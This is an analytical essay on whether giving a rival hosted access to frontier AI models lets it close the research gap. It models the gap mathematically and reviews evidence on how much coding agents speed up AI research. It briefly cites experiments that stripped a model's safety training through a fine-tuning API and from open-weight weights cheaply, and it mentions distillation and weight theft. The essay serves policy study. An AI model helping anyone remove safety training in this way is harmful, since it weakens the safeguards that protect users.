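# Does access to frontier AI models speed up the recipient's own AI research?

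## What is offered, and how AI models are built

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. A handful of companies build them, mostly in the United States and China. Several researchers have proposed that whoever leads in the technology should offer other states or firms access to its models if they accept limits on developing their own. The leader would want to keep its lead after the exchange. This may be hard, because frontier models now write software and run experiments, and a recipient could use them for its own AI research.

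### The bargain

The idea borrows from nuclear diplomacy. President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953 set out to promote the civilian uses of nuclear technology while containing its dangers. O'Keefe (2024) drew on it in *Chips for Peace*, which proposes that member states regulate frontier AI at home, share the benefits of safe systems, and use export controls on chips, among other tools, to stop outsiders from undercutting them. O'Keefe treats the sharing as compensation for the burdens of regulation and nonproliferation, and lists subsidised access to frontier models as one form it could take. Similarly, *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a set of case studies of security agreements, found that such agreements often offer clear benefits so that states join or stay. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggested, more speculatively, that an international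 body could offer its members safe AI technology if they accepted stricter regulation or limits on military AI.

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) argues that if the leader's promise to share is credible, a state that is behind may gain more by cutting its own AI investment and taking the shared benefits than by entering a risky, winner-takes-all race. The blog post *Sharing the AI Windfall* argues that the leader, in this case the United States, would also benefit, because a secure lead would let American developers slow down for safety research and testing without a rival close behind.

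The same post distinguishes benefit-sharing, which leaves the two sides' relative power roughly unchanged, from power-sharing, which changes it. It classes monitored access to advanced models as benefit-sharing and unmonitored access to the best models as power-sharing. But monitored access would also shift power if it helped the recipient's researchers catch up.

Participants at a June 2026 workshop convened by Stanford University and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace discussed a version of the bargain. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo by Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, summarises it as the United States offering other countries "assured access" to frontier AI in exchange for safety and security commitments. The memo gives several reasons to doubt that this would work. Many countries do not regard the United States as a credible long-term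 partner, some have little that Washington wants, and much of the world cares more about jobs and development than about warnings of catastrophe. On June 12, the US Commerce Department made such an offer harder to trust by ordering the AI company Anthropic to block foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order lasted only 18 days, according to Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026), but it showed foreign customers that they could lose access overnight.

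Proposals also differ in how much restraint they ask for. O'Keefe asks mainly for common safety standards. *Sharing the AI Windfall* considers asking a rival to stop certain high-risk development altogether. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, goes further and restricts research that contributes to frontier AI. These differences determine what counts as cheating. A recipient who used the provider's model for frontier AI research would break an agreement that bans such research, but not one that only caps the size of training runs.

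In a hypothetical offer, the provider is a state whose leading company has the strongest model in the world. The recipient is a state whose best developer has 500 researchers and 50,000 AI chips, and whose models are about as good as the leader's were twelve months ago, a gap of twelve months. The provider offers the recipient's developers, companies and ministries hosted access to its newest model, which runs on the provider's servers, so the recipient never holds a copy. They can use the model through a coding agent and a programming interface, at the price domestic customers pay. The provider logs all use and can withdraw access. For two years, the recipient agrees to cap the training of any model at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (the threshold above which a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report their training runs) and to let inspectors into its large data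 centres. The provider hopes the gap will still be at least twelve months at the end of the two years. The terms do not prevent the 500 researchers from using the model in their daily work.

### Kinds of access

"Access" covers several different arrangements, partly because a model is only one component of the products people use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which over 100 independent experts helped to write, distinguishes an AI model from an AI system. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content filters and web access.

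A chat product gives the least help with AI research. A researcher can paste in an error message, ask for a short program, or ask how a published method works. She then has to copy the code to her own machine, run it, and paste the result back into the chat. This saves time, but she still has to move the work from each step to the next herself.

A coding agent removes most of that carrying. It consists of a model and surrounding software, called scaffolding, which together work through long tasks with little supervision. They open files, write and run code, read the errors and correct them. The scaffolding usually runs on the customer's computers, while the model stays on the provider's. If a developer lets the agent start jobs on the developer's chips, the agent can launch a training experiment, monitor it, restart it after a crash and tabulate the results, much as an AI researcher's assistant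 would.

An application programming interface, or API, lets the recipient's own programs send requests to the model, thousands at a time if the provider allows it. The recipient can build its own coding agent on top of an API, so a provider that sold the API but withheld its coding agent would be withholding very little. The recipient can also use an API for AI research tasks other than writing code, such as having the provider's model grade the answers of a model in training or sort documents into good and bad training material.

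Some providers customise the models they host. They may adapt a model to the recipient's language or industry, or let the recipient fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on the recipient's own examples. In both cases the model stays on the provider's servers. Its value for AI research depends on the adaptation. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests offering narrow models, for healthcare or supply chains, in place of general ones, and these would be of little use to an AI developer. A general model that the recipient had tuned on its own training code would probably be more useful than the standard version. Customisation also somewhat weakens the provider's control. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers removed a closed model's safety training through its fine-tuning API, although it notes that a provider can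 detect such an attack and cut off the customer.

The broadest form of access is to the model's weights, the numbers set in training that make up the model. A model is open-weight if its developer publishes them. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model, alter it and train it further, so weights allow all the AI research that hosted access allows, and more. Toh and Jain note that a developer hosting a model can monitor use, limit its rate, spot unusual activity, revoke access, update the safeguards, investigate abuse and shut the model down. Once somebody has downloaded the weights, the developer can do none of this to that copy. In one experiment they cite, researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, for under $200 of compute. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that developers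 cannot reverse design and training decisions after release, and can trace copies only to a limited degree. O'Keefe sees a particular danger for bargains that include weights, since a recipient could break the agreement and keep them.

In the hypothetical offer, the provider keeps the model's weights, so it also keeps all the controls that Toh and Jain list. It could restrict access further by selling an older or slower version, as some proposals for access tiers recommend. But the offer includes a coding agent and an API, and a recipient can do AI research with the model through either one.

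### How developers make a language model

A language model is a large neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The strengths of these connections are called weights, and training adjusts them gradually until the network's output is good. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides model development into stages, which overlap in practice.

Developers begin by gathering text, code and images from the internet. They then remove duplicates and harmful material, and balance the topics and sources. Two teams with the same chips can end up with noticeably different models because one of them prepared its data better.

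Pretraining comes next. The network receives a stretch of text and predicts what follows. The training program measures the error and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Over billions or trillions of examples, the network picks up grammar, facts, programming languages and a good deal of reasoning. According to the report, pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips (graphics processing units, or GPUs, and similar designs). The resulting model, called a base model, continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions.

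Post-training turns the base model into something useful. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on selected examples of the behaviour they want. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, each attempt is scored, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. The scores can come from human judgements of which answer is better, or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests or a sum is correct. The report calls the version with automatic checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It finds that since January 2025 improvements in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, rather than from larger models alone. This matters for the hypothetical offer because a cap on the size of training runs mainly restricts pretraining. A recipient that obeyed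 the cap could still improve its post-training, the source of much recent progress.

Throughout this process, developers evaluate the model on problems that they kept out of the training data, adjust the post-training, and test again until the model meets their specification. Good scores often overstate how useful a model will be in practice.

According to the report, developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Besides money and chips, developers need a training recipe, which includes the mix of data, the settings, the order of the steps, and the fixes for whatever went wrong. Dennis and colleagues observe that companies rarely publish everything another developer would need to repeat their training, because they regard this information as core intellectual property. A team twelve months behind has to work out much of the recipe by experiment.

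### What AI researchers do all day

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, notes in a 2026 report on the automation of AI research that models of the process usually divide the necessary skills into software engineering and research taste. Software engineering covers writing the code for experiments and training runs, while research taste is the ability to tell which experiments are worth trying.

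A researcher might suspect that her team's pretraining data contains too many near-identical web pages. She writes a program to filter them out, then trains two small models that are identical except that only one is trained on the filtered data. Overnight one of the runs fails. Perhaps a chip broke, a badly formatted file got through, or the error measure suddenly rose for reasons nobody understands yet. She reads the logs, finds the cause and restarts the run. By the end of the week, the model trained on filtered data is slightly better, and she has to decide what to do next. The difference might be due to chance, which she can check by repeating the experiment. It might shrink or disappear in a larger model, which she can check by training one. The filter might also have removed useful computer code along with the duplicates.

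She spent most of her hours writing, launching and repairing, the parts a coding agent can most readily take on. She needed taste to suspect the duplicates and to choose among the follow-up experiments. IFP finds the evidence that AI models are improving quickly clearer for engineering than for taste.

### Compute

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train models, run them and carry out experiments. The word can refer to the number of calculations or to the chips that perform them. Final training runs and serving customers use a great deal of compute, and so do experiments, because an experiment usually means training a model, or part of one, and seeing how it turns out.

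The recipient in the hypothetical offer has 50,000 chips. If each performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what a chip of the Nvidia H100 generation manages in training, a run at the cap of 10²⁶ operations occupies all of them for about 60 days. A test at one per cent of that size occupies them all for about 14 hours. A hundred such tests therefore use as much compute as the full run, and a team of 500 people can easily think of a hundred things to test. Researchers save compute by testing on much smaller models, but this doesn't always work because some improvements that show up in a small model disappear in a large one. Reinforcement learning requires additional compute because the model has to generate a great many attempts for scoring.

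Hosted access adds research labour to this budget but no chips for experiments. When the recipient's researchers use the provider's coding agent, the model behind it runs on the provider's chips, so it uses none of the recipient's. The experiments that the agent writes and launches still run on the recipient's own 50,000 chips.

A recipient that uses access in this way still has to find its own improvements and train its own model. Distillation and theft of weights are two other ways to gain from a provider's model. In distillation, the recipient trains its model on the outputs of the provider's model and so gains some of that model's capability. In theft of weights, it copies the provider's model and needs no research of its own. IFP recommends that several US agencies help companies that face distillation. To protect weights, it recommends security guidelines that the government would first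 try out in its own facility.

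## The argument that access closes the gap

The main objection to the hypothetical offer is that the recipient's 500 researchers would do their ordinary work faster with the provider's model, and so catch up. The recipient would not need distillation or theft. The argument does need five premises:

Premise 1: Agents raise the rate of AI research.

Premise 2: The recipient's research speeds up at least as much as the provider's.

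Premise 3: Scarce compute does not cancel the recipient's gain.

Premise 4: The recipient could not get the same help from models it already has.

Premise 5: The provider cannot keep AI research out while allowing other uses.

Conclusion: Access narrows the gap.

### Who makes the argument

Anthropic has come closest to stating this argument in full, though it did so in several steps. Its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended its ban on customers in China to any firm more than half owned by companies based there, wherever the firm operates. One reason it gave was that such firms could use Anthropic's models to advance their own AI development "through techniques like distillation", which is copying rather than research.

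In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that by building powerful models it might help other developers build them sooner. It listed several ways this could happen: distillation, leaks of intellectual property, what rivals can infer by studying its models, and the investment and chip supply that its commercial success attracts. The list doesn't include rivals using its model, Claude, as a research assistant. But in June, Anthropic cited this passage as the reason for new safeguards in Claude Fable 5 against frontier LLM development. It worries that other developers will build equally risky systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". Anthropic also conceded in the February report that faster AI development might not raise risk overall, partly because speed may preserve the lead of democracies over authoritarian states. That would be a reason not to give an authoritarian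 rival access.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition between the United States and China, claims that Chinese developers use American models "as tools to accelerate their own AI R&D". In the second of its two scenarios for 2028, continued access of this kind helps them approach parity. The scenario also includes distillation, offshore data centres and looser chip controls, and Anthropic does not separate their effects. Anthropic competes with these developers and would benefit from rules that hold them back, so its account needs support from other evidence.

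The economics of catching up look even worse for the leader in an example from *Parker Whitfill's quick takes*, a set of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum. Suppose OpenAI trains GPT-6, which trains GPT-7, which trains GPT-8. A fast follower could then use GPT-8 to train GPT-9 and take the lead without having paid to develop the models in between. Whitfill was replying to the claim that models which build their own successors could secure America's lead over China. The example assumes that the follower can use the leader's best model as freely as the leader can. One commenter predicts instead that companies will keep their best agents for themselves and sell weaker or narrower ones.

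AI companies expect the opposite outcome, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), a paper on delegating AI research to AI agents. They think an early advantage could compound into a durable lead once models help build their successors. The paper quotes words for this view that also appear in Anthropic's *2028*, which describes a compounding advantage in compute. More chips allow more experiments, which yield better algorithms, and models that do research speed up this cycle. On this account, the leader's chips keep it ahead even if the follower has a good AI assistant. Whether the leader stays ahead depends on how much each side speeds up.

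### The gap as a sum

The gap is the number of months since the leader had the recipient's current capabilities. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a mathematical model of a leader and a follower, calls this the calendar lag. It distinguishes the lag from the capability gap, which is the difference in capability between the two, and from catch-up time, which is how long the follower would take to catch up if the leader stopped.

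Let s_R be the recipient's speed and s_L the leader's, where speed 1 is the pace of both before the agreement. Speed here means total progress, including whatever a developer learns by copying others. During one month the recipient covers a stretch of research of length s_R. The leader covered the same stretch G months earlier, at the speed it had then, and took s_R / s_L(t − G) months over it. So the gap changes at the rate

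G′(t) = 1 − s_R(t) / s_L(t − G)

The time gap shrinks if the recipient now moves faster than the leader did at the same point. The leader's speed today affects the gap only once the recipient reaches the point where the leader is today.

Suppose the gap is six months and both sides have been moving at speed 1. The recipient gets access on the first day of the agreement, which raises its speed to 1.2. If the leader stays at 1, the gap falls by 0.2 months every month, and after a year it is 3.6 months. These numbers are invented, though six months is the top of the range that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has estimated for its own lag, according to *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026).

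Now suppose the leader's speed rises to 1.3 on the same day. The gap still falls to 5 months over the first five months, because the recipient is covering ground that the leader covered at its old speed. After that, the recipient is covering ground that the leader covered at 1.3, so the gap grows by 1 − 1.2/1.3, or about 0.08 months a month. It is about 5.5 months at month 12 and returns to 6 months at month 18.

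These illustrative cases all start from a gap of six months:

| Recipient's speed | Leader's speed | Gap at month 5 | Gap at month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 1.2 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 3.6 |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 1.2 | 1.3 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| 1.0 | 1.3 | 6.0 | 7.4 |

The recipient's uplift is the same in the second, third and fourth rows, but the gap at month 12 ranges from 3.6 to 5.5 months. The outcome depends on relative uplift, meaning how much the recipient speeds up compared with the leader, and this is hard to observe early. At month 5 the gap is 5 months in all three rows, so a provider that reviewed the agreement then could not tell from the gap whether it was losing its lead or about to extend it.

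The last two rows show how much lead a provider loses by giving access while it is itself speeding up. At month 12 the gap is 5.5 months with access and 7.4 without, so access has reduced the lead by almost two months, even though the gap with access is about the same as at the start. The loss is larger in catch-up time. If the leader stopped at month 12, the recipient would catch up in 6 months with access and 9.6 without. Catch-up time is more relevant for a leader that wants its lead so it can pause for safety work.

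In the hypothetical offer, the gap is twelve months and the agreement lasts two years. With the same speeds of 1.2 for the recipient and 1.3 for the leader, the gap at the end would be about 11 months, just short of the provider's aim, compared with nearly 15 without access. To keep the full twelve months, the leader would need at least twice the recipient's uplift, for example 40 per cent against 20. This is because the recipient would end the agreement where the leader was at month 12, having had 24 months of uplift to get there while the leader had only 12. A leader that had already been using its new model in-house for some months before the agreement would need less than twice the recipient's uplift.

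The calculation holds speeds constant, while real uplift changes with each new model. It also omits one reason followers tend to keep up. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the spread of knowledge closes a fixed fraction of the capability gap every month, so a large lead erodes faster than a small one. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how knowledge spreads as researchers talk, change employers, and rebuild advances from public information. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. None of this requires access to the leader's model, so it would continue if the provider withdrew its offer.

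### If a premise is false

The claim that access closes the gap can mean that access makes the gap smaller than it is today (the strong version) or only smaller than it would have been without access (the weak version). Not every premise supports both versions.

Premise 1 supports both, and if it is false, only the risk of distillation and theft remains. The current dispute is over the size of the effect. In its June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that it had seen no sustained doubling of its own pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. But the argument doesn't depend on a doubling, since a 20 per cent speedup is enough to change the gap by months.

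If premise 2 is false, the strong version fails, at least over a long agreement, but the weak version still holds. The recipient falls further behind, but more slowly than it would without help. A provider that cares only about staying ahead could accept this, but one that wants the longest possible lead could not.

Premise 3 may hold only for some recipients. If experiments are already queuing for chips, faster coding only lengthens the queue, so a recipient with few chips gains little, while one with idle chips would still gain. The provider could choose recipients by how much compute they have, or sell access freely and restrict chips. Anthropic's *2028* makes two claims that are in some tension. It says that compute limits Chinese developers and that better algorithms are no substitute for it, but it also says that using American models for research is one of the ways those developers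 have stayed close. These claims can both be true if research labour helps a developer get more out of its chips, but then the shortage of chips reduces the gain from access without cancelling it.

If premise 4 fails, both sides of the debate have a weaker case. The recipient would speed up whether or not it signed, so the gap might narrow, but access would not be the cause and refusing it would not help. What matters is marginal uplift, the gain over the recipient's next-best tool. Chinese developers already have a good alternative. Gordon puts DeepSeek's V4 at about the level of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which Anthropic and OpenAI released in February and March 2026. This makes the offer less dangerous but also less attractive, since a recipient will not accept limits on its own development in return for something it nearly has.

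If premise 5 is false, the argument applies only to unfiltered access. The provider could serve the recipient's hospitals and ministries but refuse its AI researchers, without narrowing the gap. Whitfill asks whether anyone has explained how a company could stop its model from helping competitors, either legally or technically. Anthropic's safeguard in Fable 5 is an attempt to prevent such help. Filters like this will most likely succeed only in part, because one that blocks work on pretraining pipelines may still allow the everyday debugging that takes up much of a researcher's week.

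### The case against withholding

The opposing view is that refusing access makes rivals stronger. Jamison (2026), in *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, argues that export restrictions work for a while but create a strong incentive to find other suppliers, who then stay in the market. He thinks AI is especially prone to this because developers improve their models with data and feedback from users, so customers turned away by American companies would help improve someone else's models. Jamison is mainly concerned with ordinary foreign customers, and he accepts that denying advanced capabilities to adversarial governments sometimes makes sense.

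There is good evidence that restrictions lead customers to switch to other developers. The day after Anthropic extended its ban in September 2025, the Chinese developer Zhipu offered to move Claude's users to its own model, GLM-4.5. Users only had to change the web address their programs sent requests to, according to Telecom Live's *China's AI startup Zhipu offers plan for Claude AI users to migrate* (2025). When Anthropic suspended two models in June 2026 after the US government's order, American companies' use of Chinese models surged, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI usage by US firms soared after Mythos restrictions*. Price was also a factor, since the Chinese models cost as little as a twentieth as much. In the same month, Anthropic's limits on AI research in Fable 5 angered people who build open models. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, a newsletter post by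 one of them, describes the limits as a way to entrench the company's lead and reports that the limits had galvanised his peers.

China also has its own coding agents, which matter more for AI research than chat products do. The Next Web's *Beijing flagged Claude Code as a back door* lists tools from ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu that could replace Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. ByteDance's Trae had 1.6 million monthly users by the end of 2025. It is hard to tell how much American restrictions contributed to this, because the Chinese government wants self-reliance in any case and had just warned organisations about a tracking mechanism in Claude Code, and domestic tools are cheaper. Zhipu's newest tool still lets users switch to OpenAI's and Google's models mid-project, which suggests that Zhipu sees some value in them.

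Anthropic replies in *2028* that Beijing was spending heavily on its own chip industry for years before the export controls, and that Chinese developers' innovations have so far not made up for their shortage of compute. This answers a different claim from Jamison's, because a coding agent is much easier to build than an advanced chip factory.

The case against withholding access, as far as the gap is concerned, is that refusal makes premise 4 false sooner. That alone would not make refusal a mistake. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a recipient without access works at speed 1 for a year while it builds its own agent, and then rises to 1.2, the speed that access would have given it from the start. It has permanently lost 2.4 months of research at the old pace. If its own agent is better and takes it to 1.3, it needs two more years to make up the loss. So refusal eventually puts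 the recipient's research further ahead than access would have only if it leads the recipient to build a better agent than the provider would have sold it. The provider does lose influence much sooner if it refuses, because it can neither monitor nor withdraw a tool that the recipient owns.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, questions whether a leader should want a gap. In this economic model, three companies race through the final stage of AI development in 18 months, because each wants to finish first and bears only part of the risk of catastrophe that its speed creates. If every company published its findings immediately, none could get ahead and each would bear the full risk of its own research, so they would slow to the pace they would choose together, about 69 months. A delay before publication would bring back some of the racing. Hosted access shares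 far less than full publication, since the recipient can use a model but does not get the research behind it. The economic model also leaves out foreign rivals, so it does not settle what one state should offer another.

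## How much agents speed up AI research

Premise 1 is that agents raise the rate of AI research. Published figures vary widely. In one careful experiment, AI tools slowed programmers down by 19 per cent, while Anthropic reports that its best model made a piece of training code run 52 times faster. Both figures may be right because they measure different things, but neither measures the rate of research.

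### Task speed, team output and progress

Task speed is how much faster someone finishes a piece of work, such as a bug fix, with the tool than without. Team output is how much finished work a group produces in a month. Progress is how quickly a developer's models improve, and this is what determines the gap. A gain in task speed usually produces a smaller gain in team output and an even smaller one in progress.

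Take a researcher who works 50 hours a week and spends 20 of them, or 40 per cent, writing and fixing code. An agent makes that part five times faster, so it now takes 4 hours. The other 30 hours, which she spends reading, planning, interpreting results and talking to colleagues, are unchanged. She finishes her old week's work in 34 hours, and 50 divided by 34 is 1.47. In general, if a share p of the work becomes k times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

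1 / ((1 − p) + p / k)

If the agent wrote all her code instantly, she would still need 30 hours for the rest of her work, so she could work at most 1.67 times faster overall. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. To work 1.2 times faster overall, as the recipient did in the earlier examples, she would need to code only about 1.7 times faster.

This assumes that she keeps doing the same mix of work. But she may run three versions of an experiment where she used to run one, because writing the code now takes her almost no time. She would then run more than 1.47 times as many experiments, though the extra ones would be less useful, since she would have run the most promising version anyway.

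Her team's progress speeds up by less than its output, partly because the experiments need chips, which may already be busy. A follower also makes some of its progress by learning from others. Suppose half of the recipient's progress comes from its own research and half from what other developers publish or let slip. If its own research goes 1.47 times faster and the rest stays the same, the fivefold gain in coding raises its total rate of progress, which is the rate that matters for the agreement, by only about 24 per cent. The gain is somewhat larger if the agent also helps the team reproduce published work.

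### Experiments on single tasks

In the best-known experiment on task speed, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. The programmers had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

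The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent. After finishing the tasks, they still believed it had saved them 20 per cent. Machine-learning and economics experts were even further off, forecasting savings of 38 and 39 per cent.

The setting worked against the tools because the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict quality standards, the programmers knew them extremely well, and fewer than half had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues warn against concluding that AI is unhelpful elsewhere. Some AI research resembles this setting, such as maintaining a large training system that the same engineers have built up over years, but writing a short throwaway script to test an idea does not. The mismatch between people's estimates and the measured times matters beyond this study because AI companies often measure their own speedup by asking their staff.

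METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the original group. This time the returning developers took 18 per cent less time with AI, with an uncertainty range from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. The new recruits took 4 per cent less time, with a range from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. The data therefore do not rule out, for either group, that AI made no difference.

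METR (2026) considers the new figures unreliable and probably too low. Many developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI for $50 an hour (the first study paid $150). Of those who did take part, 30 to 50 per cent said they held back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. The developers and tasks that would have shown the largest gains are therefore the most likely to be missing. Task times were also hard to measure, because developers often start on something else while waiting for an agent.

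METR thinks developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data "very weak evidence" for the size of the change. A cleaner experiment would be hard to run now because too few good programmers will agree to work without AI tools.

### What teams produce

Company records avoid this problem because they include everyone's work, including that of people who dislike AI. Their weakness is that nobody assigned the tools at random.

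He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests each engineer completed a month. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues normally review before it is added. The company did not limit how much its engineers could spend on AI tools.

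The company reached the target, but only in the tenth month. The average developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Some of this rise would probably have happened without AI, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after first using the tools, then subtracted the change over the same months among developers whose use had stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by a factor of 1.46, which is close to the 1.47 in the worked example only by coincidence. Output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer started using AI and kept growing with use. Under two stricter statistical methods, the average effect of starting was only about 14 and 18 per cent, and neither result is significant at the 5 per cent level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that builds up over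 time.

The extra pull requests appear to be substantive. They were more often new features and bug fixes than routine maintenance, and the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. The gain was 44 per cent in projects begun since 2022 and 12 per cent in older ones, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. Code for AI experiments is usually new, so the 44 per cent figure may be the better guide for research.

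Each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests, and the share that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent. The share that received a written comment from a person fell from 39 to 21 per cent. Automated reviewers took over much of the work. The company undid more changes than before, but the share it undid did not rise. That share would not reveal slower damage, such as code that nobody understands any longer. Spending on Claude Code per developer rose about twentyfold in nine months, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold.

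Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the gain further, from typing code to releasing software. They combined the public records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, with Microsoft's data on who used which tools. To avoid comparing users of AI with people who were secretly using it too, they matched each one with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier. The tools included autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone until the task is finished. For developers who had adopted all of them, the average effects were:

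| Measure | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with human bottlenecks. Somebody has to review each change, decide whether it belongs in the product and prepare the release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what the tools produce and the human effort that follows. The elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another. When it is below 1, increasing one input while the other stays fixed can raise output only up to a limit, so even unlimited code would increase the number of releases by a finite amount.

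They also found that the number of new apps rose across four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores, but people did not use new apps more in total during the apps' first three months. The additional apps may be poor, or users may need more time to find them. The data leave out software that companies write for their own use, which includes nearly all of an AI developer's code.

In AI research, the closest equivalent to a software release is an improvement that passes testing and enters the training recipe. Whether the gains from agents shrink as much before that point as they do in ordinary software depends on how much human effort each step still needs. Part of that effort is review, and AI developers already seem to be doing less of it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the code of 224 organisations with AI projects and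 found traceable AI use in 17 per cent of pull requests by the end of its study period. People generally reviewed less where there were more signs of automation, and the number of reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell for all code. Skipping review saves time immediately, but a mistake in an experiment can produce a plausible wrong result that misleads the team for weeks.

### Agents as machine-learning engineers

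Tests of how well agents do AI research mostly cover work that a computer can score. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) divide research into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. They point out that existing benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) concentrate on software engineering, and that a high score may not lead to higher productivity once an organisation has to fit the tool into its work.

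RE-Bench, an early test from 2025, compares agents with human experts on seven machine-learning engineering problems under the same kind of time limit. More recent tests are closer to a developer's daily work. PostTrainBench gives an agent a fixed amount of time to post-train a small language model and then scores the model on a set of questions. In another test, agents searched for ways to train a small model faster and, according to the company that ran it, beat the best human result.

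METR uses a different measure, the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's time horizons of about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tasks can measure. Anthropic estimates that the time horizon doubles about every four months, down from every seven, although IFP still uses seven.

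An agent with a 12-hour time horizon does not necessarily speed up research by much. Suppose a researcher gives an agent a 12-hour task, spends an hour checking the result, and does the work herself if the agent has failed, as it does half the time. On average the task takes 7 hours of her time, so she is 1.7 times faster. If checking takes four hours, she is only 1.2 times faster. Checking time matters as much as the horizon, and METR's figure does not include it.

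The 52-fold speedup comes from a test that Anthropic runs on each new model. The model is given code that trains a small AI model and must make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic cautions that the size of the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code was, and that nobody should expect the same factor on real training runs, where engineers have already tuned the code. The comparison with the human is more informative, since it shows that the model did far better on a well-defined, automatically scored task than an expert does in a working day.

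This kind of engineering is directly valuable to a recipient. If a team with 50,000 chips made its training code run 10 per cent faster, it would gain the equivalent of 5,000 more chips, unless its engineers had already found the same savings.

### Choosing what to try

Agents do much worse when they have no score to judge their ideas by. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two papers that human researchers had not yet published, so the agents could not have seen the answers. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model that makes predictions from tables is given unfamiliar data. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional credit for renting chips to produce a paper on each question. The original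 authors then graded its papers as they would conference submissions.

The agents did all the engineering without help, except for one bug in the agent software itself that the organisers had to fix. They surveyed the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset the papers. They did better than expected, since nine of eleven collaborators whom Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

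Both papers failed badly, and the authors scored them 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents' initial ideas resembled those of the human researchers, but the agents tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial data and gave up on them too soon. In the personas project, the agent set aside 42 hours for exploring but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers, which the agents could ask for criticism, found many of the flaws that the human experts later named, but the agents added caveats to their claims instead of changing their plans. Both agents finished with more than half their budget unspent. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software failed in much the same ways.

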